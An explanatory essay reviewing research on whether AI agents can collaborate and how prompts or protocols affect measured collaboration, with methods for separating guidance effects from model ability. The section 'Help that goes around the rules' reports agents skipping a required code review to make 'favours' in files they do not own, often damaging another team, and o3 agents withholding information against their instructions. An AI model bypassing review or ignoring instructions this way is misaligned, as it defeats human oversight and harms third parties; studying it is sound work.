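One program written by Claude Fable 5.1 plays the cook who knows the recipe. It puts markers on counters to show its partner which dish to make, using one pattern for the first recipe and three possible patterns for the second. Once the signal for the second recipe is complete, the program switches to another pattern if the pot stays empty for 20 steps, or if the partner starts on the wrong ingredient after the signal has been in place for 10 steps. It can switch up to four times in a game.

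Another Fable program handles the opposite role. It starts with 17 possible meanings for its partner's position and direction, including no meaning at all, and adjusts the weight of each as deliveries turn out right or wrong. GPT-6 Astra wrote a cook that treats a change in the signal after food is in the pot as a sign that it has started the wrong dish. It can then set the finished dish aside instead of delivering it.

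These are ways of establishing and repairing common ground, which many of the 2025 maze players failed to do. Nobody gave the models a procedure for it. In the logs, Fable also built partners with different habits to test its drafts against, although the instructions didn't suggest this.

### The newer models or the chance to revise?

The models in the earlier study wrote their programs in one pass, so a better harness might explain the whole improvement. Chirra and colleagues tested this by limiting three of the newer models to one pass. GPT-6 Astra's programs still beat the best earlier training method in all ten settings except Hanabi, so revision can't be the main reason for that model's improvement.

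Revision helped a weaker model more. On Demo Cook Wide, programs that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one pass averaged 7 with each other, while its revised programs averaged 110. GPT-6 Astra's average rose from 186 to 211. Across the three models and ten settings, revised programs beat one-pass programs in 25 of 30 comparisons. The first draft that a model wrote in the harness, before it saw any results, beat the one-pass program in only eight of the 30, so the tools made little difference on their own.

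This comparison is limited because the two studies used different games. A cook in Overcooked has many chances to notice and correct a misunderstanding, while Alice in Cat & Dog gets one move. Chirra and colleagues report no results for Cat & Dog, so their work doesn't show whether the newest models would write a safe program for it.

### How much help the models still had

The models were given more than a goal. Their instructions warned them against private conventions and required them to keep a log of the hypothesis behind each revision, its results, and the reason for keeping or rejecting it. Nobody tested the models without the log requirement.

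The results depended on the stated aim. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise only the score with a copy, the more capable models scored higher in self-play, but their scores dropped more with programs from other runs. When the aim was to do well with strangers, the more capable models did better at that too. A strong model can evidently write either kind of program, so a developer who measures only self-play may get private conventions from a model that could have avoided them. Giving a model the right aim doesn't in itself tell it how to collaborate.

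Hanabi gives the clearest measure of what guidance added, because the models worked both with and without a written description of human players' conventions.

| Model | With the Will-Hanabi bot, no conventions | With the Will-Hanabi bot, conventions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.80 | 1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.02 | 12.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.13 | 10.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 |
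| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

Without the description of the bot's conventions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored half as much as Fable when partnered with the bot. The description raised Sol's score by 11 points, which brought it close to Fable's.

Some weaker models did worse when they were given a description of the conventions. With copies of themselves, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.8 without the description and 1.5 with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 16.8 to 11.4. One possible reason is that a program that follows only half of a convention correctly will play wrong cards and lose lives, and in this version of Hanabi a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Following a long protocol is hard in itself, and a model may fail at it for reasons that have little to do with collaboration.

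The conventions also helped mainly with partners that used them. Chirra and colleagues tested Fable with a second set of bots, trained on records of human games, and it averaged 19.3 without the written conventions and 18.2 with them. The description helped Fable understand one kind of partner more than it taught Fable to collaborate in general.

A move called the finesse shows how specific this knowledge can be. In a three-player game, one player gives a hint about a card that can't be played yet. The next player infers that they must be holding the missing card and plays it unseen. Without conventions, GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the necessary hint at 0.35% of opportunities, and their partners never completed the move. With the conventions, they gave the hint 43% of the time and completed the move 32% of the time, compared with 48% for Will-Hanabi bots.

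### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The Overcooked layouts were published before the experiment, so the models might have seen them in training. Chirra and colleagues asked the models to name the six layouts, draw them, and explain what made each one difficult. GPT-6 Astra could not name any and scored zero on explaining the difficulties, yet its programs beat every earlier method on all six. Fable and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model drew a layout exactly.

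A model that can't recall a benchmark by name may still have learned from it, so the two layouts the researchers designed themselves are a better check. On Block Grid, standard training scores 90 when an agent is paired with a copy of itself and 31 when it is paired with an agent from another run, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 66. On Pipeline Cook, standard training scores 80 and 36, and Astra's programs scored 81 and 77. Astra's programs did worse than standard training with a copy on Block Grid but far better with a partner from another run, which is hard to explain by memory of a published solution.

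In Hanabi, however, the models already knew most of the human conventions. They scored between 83% and 89% on questions about the conventions, and between 42% and 75% when they had to apply them to particular situations. So the models had some knowledge of human play even without the written description. They still improved when they got the description, which suggests that having a rule in front of them, with examples, was more useful than being able to recall it.

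Shared knowledge could also help because models that learned from much of the same text may tend to make the same choices, and their programs will then fit together without any reasoning about partners. People rely on shared background too, as Chirra and colleagues point out, so this isn't cheating. But a good result between two language models' programs may not carry over to a partner with a different background.

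### Programs are not conversations

A model with two hours to write a program can think about many possible partners, run hundreds of games and discard bad ideas. An agent in the maze or in CooperBench has to interpret a partner's message and reply during the task. The November 2026 results are about the first kind of work, so they don't show that the same models would do well at the second.

Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer models live, as Alice in Cat & Dog. At a high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol only 11%. The rest of the time they used the light. The older GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about three quarters of cases, and Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in more than 95%.

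GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that scored 202 across runs on one of the hardest Overcooked layouts, but it usually took the worse option when it had to make a single live move in Cat & Dog. The two tests differ in the game, the time available and the chance to revise, so it isn't clear which of these matters most. Having GPT-5.6 Sol write a Cat & Dog program in the two-hour harness used for Overcooked would separate the effect of the game from that of the working conditions.

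More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 much more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 never removed the wall at its low reasoning setting, but at its high setting it did so 74% of the time without any advice about conventions. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%.

Some live agents coordinated safely without guidance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing Alice, scored exactly 5 with each of four models, although it played only five games with each.

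### Help that goes around the rules

All these games reward the whole team, so helping a partner is part of the task. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) removed that reward. Its agents had separate tasks in a shared codebase, and nobody told them to help each other.

Each agent could edit only the files it owned and had to ask a reviewer for changes to any others. The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable. Suppose Alice needs a change in a settings file that Bob owns, and the reviewer doesn't answer. Bob can make the change for her without breaking any access rule, but this skips the review that was supposed to protect everyone else who uses the file.

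Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour, whether Alice asked Bob for it or he offered. Across four models, agents completed favours in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' purpose-built benchmark and in 95% of runs on their adapted version of CooperBench. A run counts if it contains even one favour, so these figures are not the chance that an agent will help on a given occasion. An agent that helped at one opportunity in ten would complete at least one favour in 61% of runs with nine opportunities.

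In some tasks, one way of doing the favour would break something that a team outside the exchange relied on. On those tasks, 43.7% of completed favours caused such damage, though a safe way always existed. By default the agents had no information about that team's losses, so the damage is better evidence of carelessness about side effects than of willingness to cause harm.

By contrast, the o3 agents in a fictional company withheld information even though their instructions told them to maximise the group's revenue. The contrast shows that agents can find a way to help each other without a protocol for doing so, and that a developer may not want them to. It doesn't show that newer models are more willing to help in general, because the models and the tasks were different.

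A rule that lets each agent make only the changes its own task requires would forbid all such favours, including the harmless ones. Choudhury and colleagues also describe a looser rule that would allow a favour if a reliable check showed that it harmed nobody else. They didn't test the looser rule, and the check could be hard to build for a large program because it would have to cover every team that uses the file.

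### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest agent teams of 2026 were far bigger than any in these experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes OpenAI agents that organised themselves without being asked.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a deliberate effort in which about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The proof settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics 88 hours after the first agents started.

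The company did much of the organising. Its software let the agents run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Staff gave some groups the versions of the problem that required proving that the flow always stays smooth, and gave others the versions that required disproving it. They also asked groups to try different approaches. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other mathematical problems and gave them that solution to build on.

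Staff also passed ideas between groups. They used Codex to collect the most useful results from each group and put these into new prompts, including prompts for the group that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians and reports an estimated computing cost of several million dollars.

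Within the groups, the agents evidently did a lot on their own. They sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work and produced the results that staff passed between groups. OpenAI doesn't describe how the agents divided the work, whether some of them led others, or how they settled disagreements. The effort shows that a very large team of agents can succeed with light direction from people, but it gives little evidence of which collaborative skills they used.

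The published totals suggest that the agents did most of their work between messages. They produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 for each message they sent. Even if messages averaged 500 tokens, they would make up only about 1% of the output. The messages could still have been essential, since one good idea can keep thousands of agents from pursuing an approach that fails. But ten thousand agents that never communicated would also have had ten thousand chances to find the proof, and OpenAI reports no such run for comparison.

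## Does needing step-by-step guidance show that an ability is missing?

One opening message from o3 made gpt-4.1-mini a much better partner in the maze, and a three-line protocol nearly doubled what some models achieved in the company game. Some researchers conclude that the models lack an ability and that the guidance substitutes for it. Others think the models had the ability all along and needed a better prompt. A third view is that models can collaborate under some conditions and not others, so the question "can it collaborate?" is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

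The wording of Davidson and colleagues' paper supports both answers. They call collaboration a "distinct axis of capability" that current training doesn't capture well enough, which suggests that something is missing. But they also recommend designing interactions to "elicit" agents' collaboration skills, which implies that the agents already have those skills.

### The case that the ability is missing

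When two agents can each solve the maze alone, the hard part of solving it together is noticing that a partner might describe the same cell differently and settling how to describe cells before this causes problems. o3 has already done this by the time gpt-4.1-mini writes its first message. Crediting gpt-4.1-mini with the result would be like crediting a pupil with solving an equation after the teacher has written out which operation to perform on each line.

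Often there will also be nobody to give agents guidance. Davidson and colleagues point out that even if developers could write a protocol for every situation, they couldn't make other organisations' agents follow it. Researchers tried something similar in the 1990s, when they designed common languages for software agents. These languages depended on designers agreeing in advance what messages meant, and the designers of FIPA, one of the best known, also assumed that all agents were truthful and cooperative. Davidson and colleagues quote a 1998 review by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who found that agents from different vendors, "or even different research projects", still couldn't communicate. Newer standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's A2A also require every participant to conform to an interface.

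An ability that appears only when prompted isn't dependable, because someone has to notice that a prompt is needed. An agent that checks coordinates only when reminded will fail when nobody thinks to remind it.

The best reply is that a short instruction can't contain much of a skill. Someone who knows no Finnish can't answer in Finnish just because they're told to. If one sentence about coordinates turned an agent from a bad partner into a good one, the agent must already have been able to read a map in a given notation, compare it with someone else's and plan a route from the result. The shorter and more general the guidance, the more of the skill must come from the model.

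### The case that only the prompt is lacking

Telling a model how to collaborate does not change its weights, so whatever it can do with the instructions must come from those weights and from what the instructions contain. This argument proves little by itself, since the weights also stay the same when the prompt contains the complete answer. It needs evidence that models often fail for reasons unrelated to the skill in question.

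In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Most English speakers lose track of "The cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was mouldy", but they can work it out with a pencil. They know the grammar but have trouble holding the sentence in memory.

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen examined comparisons between people and language models on nested sentences of this kind, in which the people had received instructions and practice but the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had. The human results also suggested that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. An observer who tested people without practice could have concluded that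 they lacked the ability too.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that a fair comparison between people and machines has to allow for limits that affect only one of them. Comparing models using an identical prompt can be unfair for the same reason, because the prompt may suit one model and hinder another, as the maze prompt apparently hindered Cohere's models.

The cognitive scientists Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024 that more demanding test formats lowered language models' scores, especially for smaller and less trained models. For example, a model may give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, yet choose the wrong one when asked which is grammatical. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) calls it "auxiliary oversight" when evaluators overlook factors like this that hold a model back despite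 its competence.

Many things other than a missing ability could explain the agents' failures in the collaboration tests. The maze prompt told agents to hurry, and the CooperBench prompt gave detailed advice about where to edit but almost none about agreeing on what to build. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) also reports that changing only an agent's context changed how reliably it behaved, although Bousetouane is affiliated with the company that makes the evaluation software.

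However, which demands count as auxiliary depends on what the test is for. A tester can simplify the wording of a grammar question and still measure grammar. Similarly, removing the instruction to hurry makes the maze a cleaner test of collaboration. But the need to agree on coordinates is part of what the tester wants to measure, so supplying them turns the maze into a test of something else.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. A new employee's briefing usually covers what the company wants and where to find things. Employers rarely tell new employees to answer colleagues' questions, because they expect people to know that already. Lampinen's examples showed the models what sort of answer the test required without solving the new sentences for them. The comparison is fair when an agent's guidance likewise explains the task without solving it, and misleading when the guidance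 contains the answer.

A carefully tuned prompt can also make a model look more capable than it will be in use. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of AI scholars who warn against inferring broad capabilities from narrow tests. They say, for example, that success on Mathematical Olympiad problems doesn't prove expert mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. Similarly, if two agents work well together under one polished protocol, that doesn't show they can adapt when the protocol doesn't fit.

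### The case that capability depends on conditions

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives? (2026)*, a paper on what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning, defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given task. If that probability is below a tiny threshold, ε, success is practically impossible. If it is at or above a higher threshold, δ, the model is reliable. Between the two, the model sometimes succeeds, but any one success may be luck.

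Suppose two agents agree on coordinates in 30% of mazes without help and in 95% after a one-line reminder, and δ is 0.9. This definition counts the reminder as part of the task, so the agents face two different tasks. With the same weights, they are erratic without the reminder and reliable with it. Once we know both probabilities, we learn nothing more by asking whether the agents "really" have the ability.

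Real tests seldom measure such probabilities for one task at a time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, which it calls "capability slices". A single failure is "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since it may come from chance, ambiguous wording or a grading program that misread the answer. For collaboration, a model might be capable on a slice of mazes where its partner is a copy of itself, but not on a slice where its partner is a stranger.

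On one common philosophical analysis of "can", someone can do a thing if there are some conditions in which they would reliably do it. This is too generous for language models, because any model that can copy text will reliably produce the right route through a maze if the prompt includes that route.

Another analysis, which goes back to G. E. Moore in the early 20th century, is that someone can do a thing if they would succeed if they tried. For a model, "trying" can mean that its output is best explained as directed at the task, whether or not any inner effort is involved. Evidence for this would be output that changes when a relevant fact changes but not when only the wording does. For example, an agent that worked out its route will change it if someone moves a wall across it, whereas an agent that copied the route won't.

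Guidance can get a model to attempt the right task, or it can make the model more likely to succeed once it tries. The bonus that made o3's agents share more in the company game, for example, probably changed what they tried to do more than how well they could do it.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about the model or the product built on it. If a developer puts the same collaboration protocol into every prompt, the protocol is effectively part of the product. The product can then collaborate even if the model can't do so without the protocol.

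One objection to the conditional view is that it makes it too easy to call a model capable, because some arrangement nearly always lets the model succeed. Anyone who makes such a claim should therefore state the conditions, confirm that they don't include the answer, and check that they will hold where the model is going to work. With those limits the conditional view has real content, but it no longer gives a general verdict, so someone still has to examine what the guidance contained.

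### What guidance can supply

Guidance can supply an aim, facts, a plan or individual steps. What it supplies is separate from how much it helps, because a single sentence containing a decisive fact can help more than a page of advice.

| What the guidance supplies | An example | What success afterwards suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Score well with strangers, not only with a copy of yourself | The model knew how to do this but was pursuing something else |
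| Facts about the situation | You keep a copy of any information you send | The model can work out what to do once it knows how things stand |
| The plan | Request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready | The model can carry out a plan, but it may be unable to devise one |
| Each step | The exact commands for merging a partner's code | The model can follow orders in this situation |

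The case that a model lacks the ability gets stronger further down the table. A model that needs to be told only the aim has shown nearly everything we could ask of a collaborator, while one that needs to be told every step has shown very little.

Guidance that supplies facts is harder to judge than the table suggests. A human player who wasn't told the Will-Hanabi bot's conventions would struggle too. In the maze, however, each agent could have asked its partner for the missing cells. Giving an agent facts it could get from its partner does part of the collaborative work for it.

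### The three-line sharing protocol

The protocol that Yadav and colleagues added to their company game gives the agents a plan but no facts about who holds which piece of information. The agents still had to look up the holders, compare them with their tasks, answer incoming messages and notice when a task was complete.

The ability probably wasn't missing, even though those three lines are the whole strategy. Yadav and colleagues deliberately made the strategy obvious, and agents that had never seen the protocol already requested, sent and submitted some of the time. It is hard to believe that DeepSeek-R1, which gained a great deal from the protocol, couldn't think to ask for what it needed. More likely, it hadn't done these things consistently, or hadn't treated them as its job. Yadav and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that the instructions change what a model takes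 "following instructions" to entail.

Yet the prompt can't have been the only problem, because Gemini-2.5-Pro did almost as well without the protocol as with it. The basic instruction to cooperate was evidently clear enough for a model that could fill in the rest, and knowing that cooperation includes answering colleagues is part of collaborating well.

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed far below the ceiling even with the protocol. They had the aim and the plan, so they probably lacked the ability to carry out the plan or keep track of it over 20 rounds. The guidance hardly helped the models that most clearly lacked an ability. A large gain from a short plan is evidence that a model could already do most of what the task required, which reverses the usual inference that a model needing guidance lacks the ability.

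A large gain doesn't show that a model could have come up with the plan. Asking the models to write down a good strategy before they played would have been a simple test.

### The stronger model's opening message

o3's opening message in the maze supplies much more: facts (its half of the map), a plan (the coordinates and the request for missing cells) and the first step. Only the aim comes from elsewhere.

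An example from Davidson and colleagues shows what o3 left for gpt-4.1-mini to do. o3 numbered the rows and columns from zero and proposed moving down from the start to (1,0). It asked gpt-4.1-mini to confirm that the cell was open and to report the cells around it, down the left-hand column and along the bottom row, so that they could plan a route. gpt-4.1-mini adopted the coordinates without difficulty. It confirmed that (1,0) was open and listed the other cells, including a wall at (2,0), directly below it. It then called the move safe and asked whether o3 agreed.

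The move was legal and might still have been useful. But the wall blocked the route down the left-hand column that o3 had been asking about, and gpt-4.1-mini reported the wall without mentioning that it blocked the route. It answered o3's questions but didn't address their purpose. One exchange can't show how the model usually behaves, but this one fits the view that o3 was supplying the collaborative skill.

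The prompt-only view fits the details of the reply better. gpt-4.1-mini adopted another agent's notation and translated its own map into it, which are both parts of grounding. It did this without step-by-step instructions, in response to an ordinary message from its partner. The argument that guidance can't exist for unknown partners doesn't quite apply here, because a capable stranger can supply the guidance on the spot and nobody has to write a protocol in advance.

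Still, the improvement came with an answer to the problem the maze was designed to pose. It would be reasonable to say that gpt-4.1-mini can collaborate when a stronger partner leads. The claim needs that condition because two copies of gpt-4.1-mini almost never finished a maze.

### Following a protocol and devising one

Following a protocol is a skill too. An agent has to recognise which instruction applies, adapt it to the case and keep following it despite distractions. The written Hanabi conventions may have lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's scores because the model lacked this skill.

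To devise a protocol, an agent must anticipate a misunderstanding, find a procedure that would prevent it, and get a partner to accept that procedure, even if the partner started with a different one. An agent that is given the finished protocol does not have to do any of this.

A person who can follow a simple procedure for sharing information could usually have suggested it. There is much less reason to assume this about a language model, which has had a lot of training in following instructions and perhaps very little in working with other agents. The reverse can also happen, as when some CooperBench agents made sensible plans and then failed to carry them out.

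Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's way of doing something because people would do it differently. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs tracked 17 possible meanings for a partner's movements in Overcooked. People presumably don't cook together that way, but the program was still inferring what its partner meant.

Some guidance asks for a plan without supplying one. If a developer tells two agents to agree on how they will work before they start, the agents still have to devise the procedure themselves. This instruction is closer to stating the aim than to supplying a protocol, even if it is worded as guidance on how to collaborate. If the agents then succeed, that would be good evidence that they could devise a procedure and that they needed prompting to begin.

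### Matching the standard to the claim

Some claims are about what a model could do at best. Someone worried that criminals might organise agents into a team should count success with a protocol, because criminals can write protocols too. The relevant ability is following a procedure, so it hardly matters whether the model would have come up with the procedure on its own. Failure without guidance does little to show that the risk is low.

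Other claims are about what an agent will do reliably with strangers. Tests of these claims should include only the help that the agent will have in use. A developer who controls both agents can include a protocol in their prompts and rely on the guided score. A developer whose agent will meet other companies' agents can instruct only its own agent, so a test that gave both partners the same instructions is the wrong one to rely on.

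The same agent can pass one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose it has an independent 30% chance of coordinating successfully with each stranger it meets. In ten meetings, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and one success is enough to show that it can succeed. Its chance of succeeding all ten times is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of succeeding in all ten meetings.

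Capable people also use protocols to prevent occasional mistakes. Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions back to them, although both can hold a conversation, because even an occasional misunderstanding would be too dangerous. A model that needs a protocol to raise its success rate from 95% to 99.9% is in a similar position, but one that needs it to get from 1% to 50% probably lacks something that the protocol supplies.

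## How can a test separate what the guidance supplies from what the model supplies?

Guidance can raise a team's score without improving how its members collaborate. For example, telling two coding agents to read their specifications twice would probably help each of them write better code even when working alone. A researcher can check for this by giving a single agent the same guidance and measuring how much its score improves.

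That comparison is the first step of the longer procedure below, which combines methods from economics, education and AI research. No published test of collaboration appears to follow the whole procedure.

### Four scores instead of two

The researcher measures success on the same kind of task under four conditions.

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | *S*₀ | *S*₁ |
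| A team | *C*₀ | *C*₁ |

The part of the team's gain that is specific to collaboration is

(*C*₁ − *C*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

This is also how much the guidance narrows the collaboration gap. Economists call the calculation "difference-in-differences" and use it to separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway.

Suppose guidance raises the solo score from 80 to 84 and the team score from 40 to 70. The team gains 30 points, but a lone agent gains 4 from the same guidance, so the other 26 are specific to collaboration. The gap between the solo and team scores falls from 40 points to 14.

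None of the main experiments on mazes, shared code or the fictional company reports all four scores. Davidson and colleagues measured how o3's opening message affected a pair of agents, but not how it would affect one agent working alone. In the company game, no agent can finish a task alone, so *S* doesn't exist. Khatua and colleagues published results only for their final prompt.

Some advice only makes sense with a partner, so the solo version may need small changes. For example, "Agree on coordinates before you move" could become "Write down how you number the rows and columns before you move", which might help a solo agent that has to combine two half-maps.

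The result also needs more data than a single score, because it combines the errors of four measurements. If each score in the example came from 100 separate tasks, the margin of error on the 26 points would be about 17 points either way. With 400 tasks per score, it would be about 8. Using the same tasks in all four conditions usually reduces the margin further.

A large difference can still mean that the collaboration came from the guidance. o3's opening message, which contained half the map, would probably produce a large difference. The calculation shows where the guidance helped, but the researcher still has to find out which part of it helped and how.

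### Scores near the ceiling

An agent that already succeeds 96% of the time can't gain more than 4 points, however useful the guidance is. Suppose general advice such as "check your work" halves the failures of both solo agents and teams. A solo score of 96 rises to 98, and a team score of 40 rises to 70. Subtracting the solo gain from the team gain leaves 30 − 2 = 28 points, which would be counted as "specific to collaboration" even though the advice halved failures in both cases.

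Comparing failures as well as successes exposes the problem. In the earlier example, the guidance cut the solo agent's failures by a fifth (from 20 to 16) and the team's by half (from 60 to 30), so it did help the team more. In the second example, it cut both by half.

*JudgeAgent* (2025) describes a likely example of this. Its system looks for gaps in a model's knowledge and then prompts the model about them. The prompts helped stronger models mainly on medium and hard questions, perhaps because those models had already mastered the easy ones. A test with only easy questions would have made the prompts seem useless to strong models.

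Very low scores hide improvements too. If a team has three separate problems and the guidance fixes one, the team may still finish nothing. Tasks that a lone agent solves between about 40% and 80% of the time leave room for the team's score to rise or fall, and partial credit helps when that score is close to zero.

### Adding controls one at a time

The next step is to change one thing about the guided test and run it again. The table continues the invented example, in which the team scores 40 without guidance and 70 with it.

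| Change | Invented team score | What the result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A text of equal length about teamwork, with no plan in it | 44 | That a longer prompt, or any mention of teamwork, explains most of the gain |
| The same plan in different words | 68 | That the gain depends on one lucky phrasing |
| A wrong plan | 31 | That any plan would have helped, whatever it contained |
| A partner running on another developer's model | 66 with the plan, 38 without | That the plan works only between copies of one model |
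| No plan, but as many tokens and turns as the guided team used | 43 | That the guided team did better only because it did more work |
| Newly made tasks | 67 with the plan, 39 without | That the agents remembered the solutions |

In the maze, the wrong plan could have the agents propose moves straight away and describe their maps only after a disagreement. If that raised the score as much as the good plan did, the plan's content would hardly matter, and the agents probably just needed a push to start coordinating. If the score fell, the agents were following the plan. An arbitrary but workable plan, such as counting columns from the right, would show whether the agents can follow an unfamiliar convention.

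If the agent will have to work with strangers, the test should give the plan only to that agent. The partner also needs to vary, because in the Hanabi results the written conventions helped a lot with one kind of bot but didn't help with another.

New mazes are easy to generate, but a model may have read about the maze experiment and remember the remedy for the trouble with rows and columns without remembering any particular maze. A better check also changes the source of confusion. In Minecraft, a building game used as a test environment, researchers can change the rules so that a fact the model remembers about the game is no longer true.

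No published study of collaboration appears to have used a wrong plan or a text of matched length. Hayler and colleagues came close. They found that in Cat & Dog, worked examples from other games helped much less than a short principle, which suggests that the amount of text wasn't what mattered.

### How much scores move by themselves

A control is useful only if the researcher knows how much scores vary when the same prompts are run again. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles written by people, then tested them again with all the hints removed. Only 40 of the puzzles had hints, so the other 215 prompts were identical in both runs, and the change in their scores measures this variation.

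Without hints, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 10.5 points on the 40 puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 15. Nearly all of the loss was on puzzles that originally had two or more hints. On the 215 unchanged puzzles, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points.

That comparison makes the effect of the hints look more certain than it is. Between 9 and 13 of the unchanged puzzles went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right, so about one in ten changed its result even though the puzzle stayed the same. At that rate, about four of 40 puzzles would change, which could easily shift the score by 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5's loss is well beyond this, but GPT-6.1 Sol's is only about twice as large as an ordinary fluctuation.

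### Counting the hints

All these comparisons treat guidance as something an agent either has or lacks. Psychologists developed a finer method for children. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range of problems that a learner can't solve alone but can with suitable help. Campione, Brown and colleagues (1984) argued in *The zone of proximal development* that assessing this zone gives extra information about how a pupil will later do in the same subject. In *Dynamic assessment*, Campione and Brown (1985) presented early data from their approach, which measures how a pupil responds to help during the test.

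In the version called graduated prompting, the tester starts with a vague hint and gives more specific ones only if the child is still stuck. The score is the number of hints the child needed.

Bosma, Stevenson and Resing (2017), in *Differences in Need for Instruction*, used the method with 120 Dutch schoolchildren. The children were about eight years old and had scored in the lowest fifth on a national maths test. They had to put rods into holes of different depths so that the tops formed a level row or a regular staircase. They could measure as often as they liked but were supposed to avoid trying rods at random.

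If a child measured a hole and then picked a rod arbitrarily, the first hint was "Look again carefully, what do you have to do?" Later hints told the child to think about the depth of the hole and the height of the previous rod. The seventh and last showed the child exactly how long the rod had to be. Each of the six hint sequences addressed a different difficulty, such as failing to measure or to plan the height.

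Because the sequences were separate, the researchers could sort the children into four groups with different needs, which a single total would have hidden. Bosma and colleagues also describe earlier research in which the number of hints children needed was an important predictor of their success at school.

A similar ladder for the maze, again invented, could look like this:

1. Make sure that you and your partner understand each other.
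2. Check that you and your partner describe positions in the same way.
3. Before you move, agree which number is the row and which is the column.
4. Write positions as (row, column), counting from 1 at the top left.

The first hint does little more than restate the aim, and the last one supplies the convention. A pair that needs only the first hint has worked out for itself what could go wrong. As in the rod task, a researcher would want separate ladders of hints for other difficulties, such as asking for missing information or keeping a promise to a partner.

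A researcher can test each hint on a fresh copy of a language model agent, whereas a child who has heard hint 1 can't forget it before hearing hint 2. With fresh copies, the success rate for each hint isn't affected by practice or by earlier hints.

### Do more hints always help?

Counting hints assumes that a learner who succeeds with a little help will also succeed with more. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that this assumption is often wrong for language models. It gave models worked reasoning on each problem, adding one piece at a time. Between 36% and 50% of problems needed no help, and help made many others solvable. But on 68% to 75% of problems, a model that succeeded with some of the reasoning could fail when given more.

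The paper suggests that extra reasoning can distract a model. Chance could also explain some of the pattern. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of five successive levels will succeed at all five only 33% of the time, even if none of the hints does any harm. Repeated attempts at every level would distinguish distraction from chance. Either way, "needed two hints" isn't a reliable measurement when each level was tried only once.

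The wording of hints is another source of error. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes five levels of hints for training a model and limits what each may contain. The first points to the central concept and can't mention a method, the second suggests a strategy without formulas, the third names a formula or theorem, and the fourth gives the first concrete step. Similar limits would make it easier to compare hints across collaboration tests.

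*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, tried to keep hints from revealing the answer. It limited them to three sentences and banned option letters, correct values and, in a task about whether statements on sport were plausible, words such as "plausible". But it gave hints only on questions that the model had already answered wrongly. If a question has two possible answers, a model that detects this pattern can switch to the other one. Collaboration tests could have the same problem if a hint about coordinates appears only when the agents disagree about them, because its appearance would reveal the disagreement. Giving some hints after correct moves would prevent this.

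### What happened when researchers tried this with models

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, applied Vygotsky's idea to eight Llama models. They divided problems into those a model solved directly, those it solved only when the prompt contained worked examples of other problems, and those it failed either way. The tasks were solving school maths problems and judging whether a text was for or against something.

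For each problem, the researchers chose the examples that most raised the probability of the correct answer. With this help, a model with 8 billion parameters became competitive with 70-billion-parameter models on the maths problems. Choosing examples this way requires knowing the answer, so it can't be done in ordinary use. A common method that picks examples similar to the problem did about 20% worse on average. A researcher who tries many protocols and reports the best one should expect a similar drop when the agents are given new tasks.

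Examples also made models fail some problems they had solved alone. Cui and Sachan still count these as solvable by the model, which is reasonable for measuring the most that help can achieve. But judging whether guidance is worth using requires weighing these losses against the gains.

In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents help in stages. The agents had to build circuits in Minecraft that light a set of lamps in a given pattern. Larger circuits depend on details of the game that models don't remember accurately, such as how far a signal travels before it fades, so the agents have to find these details by experiment.

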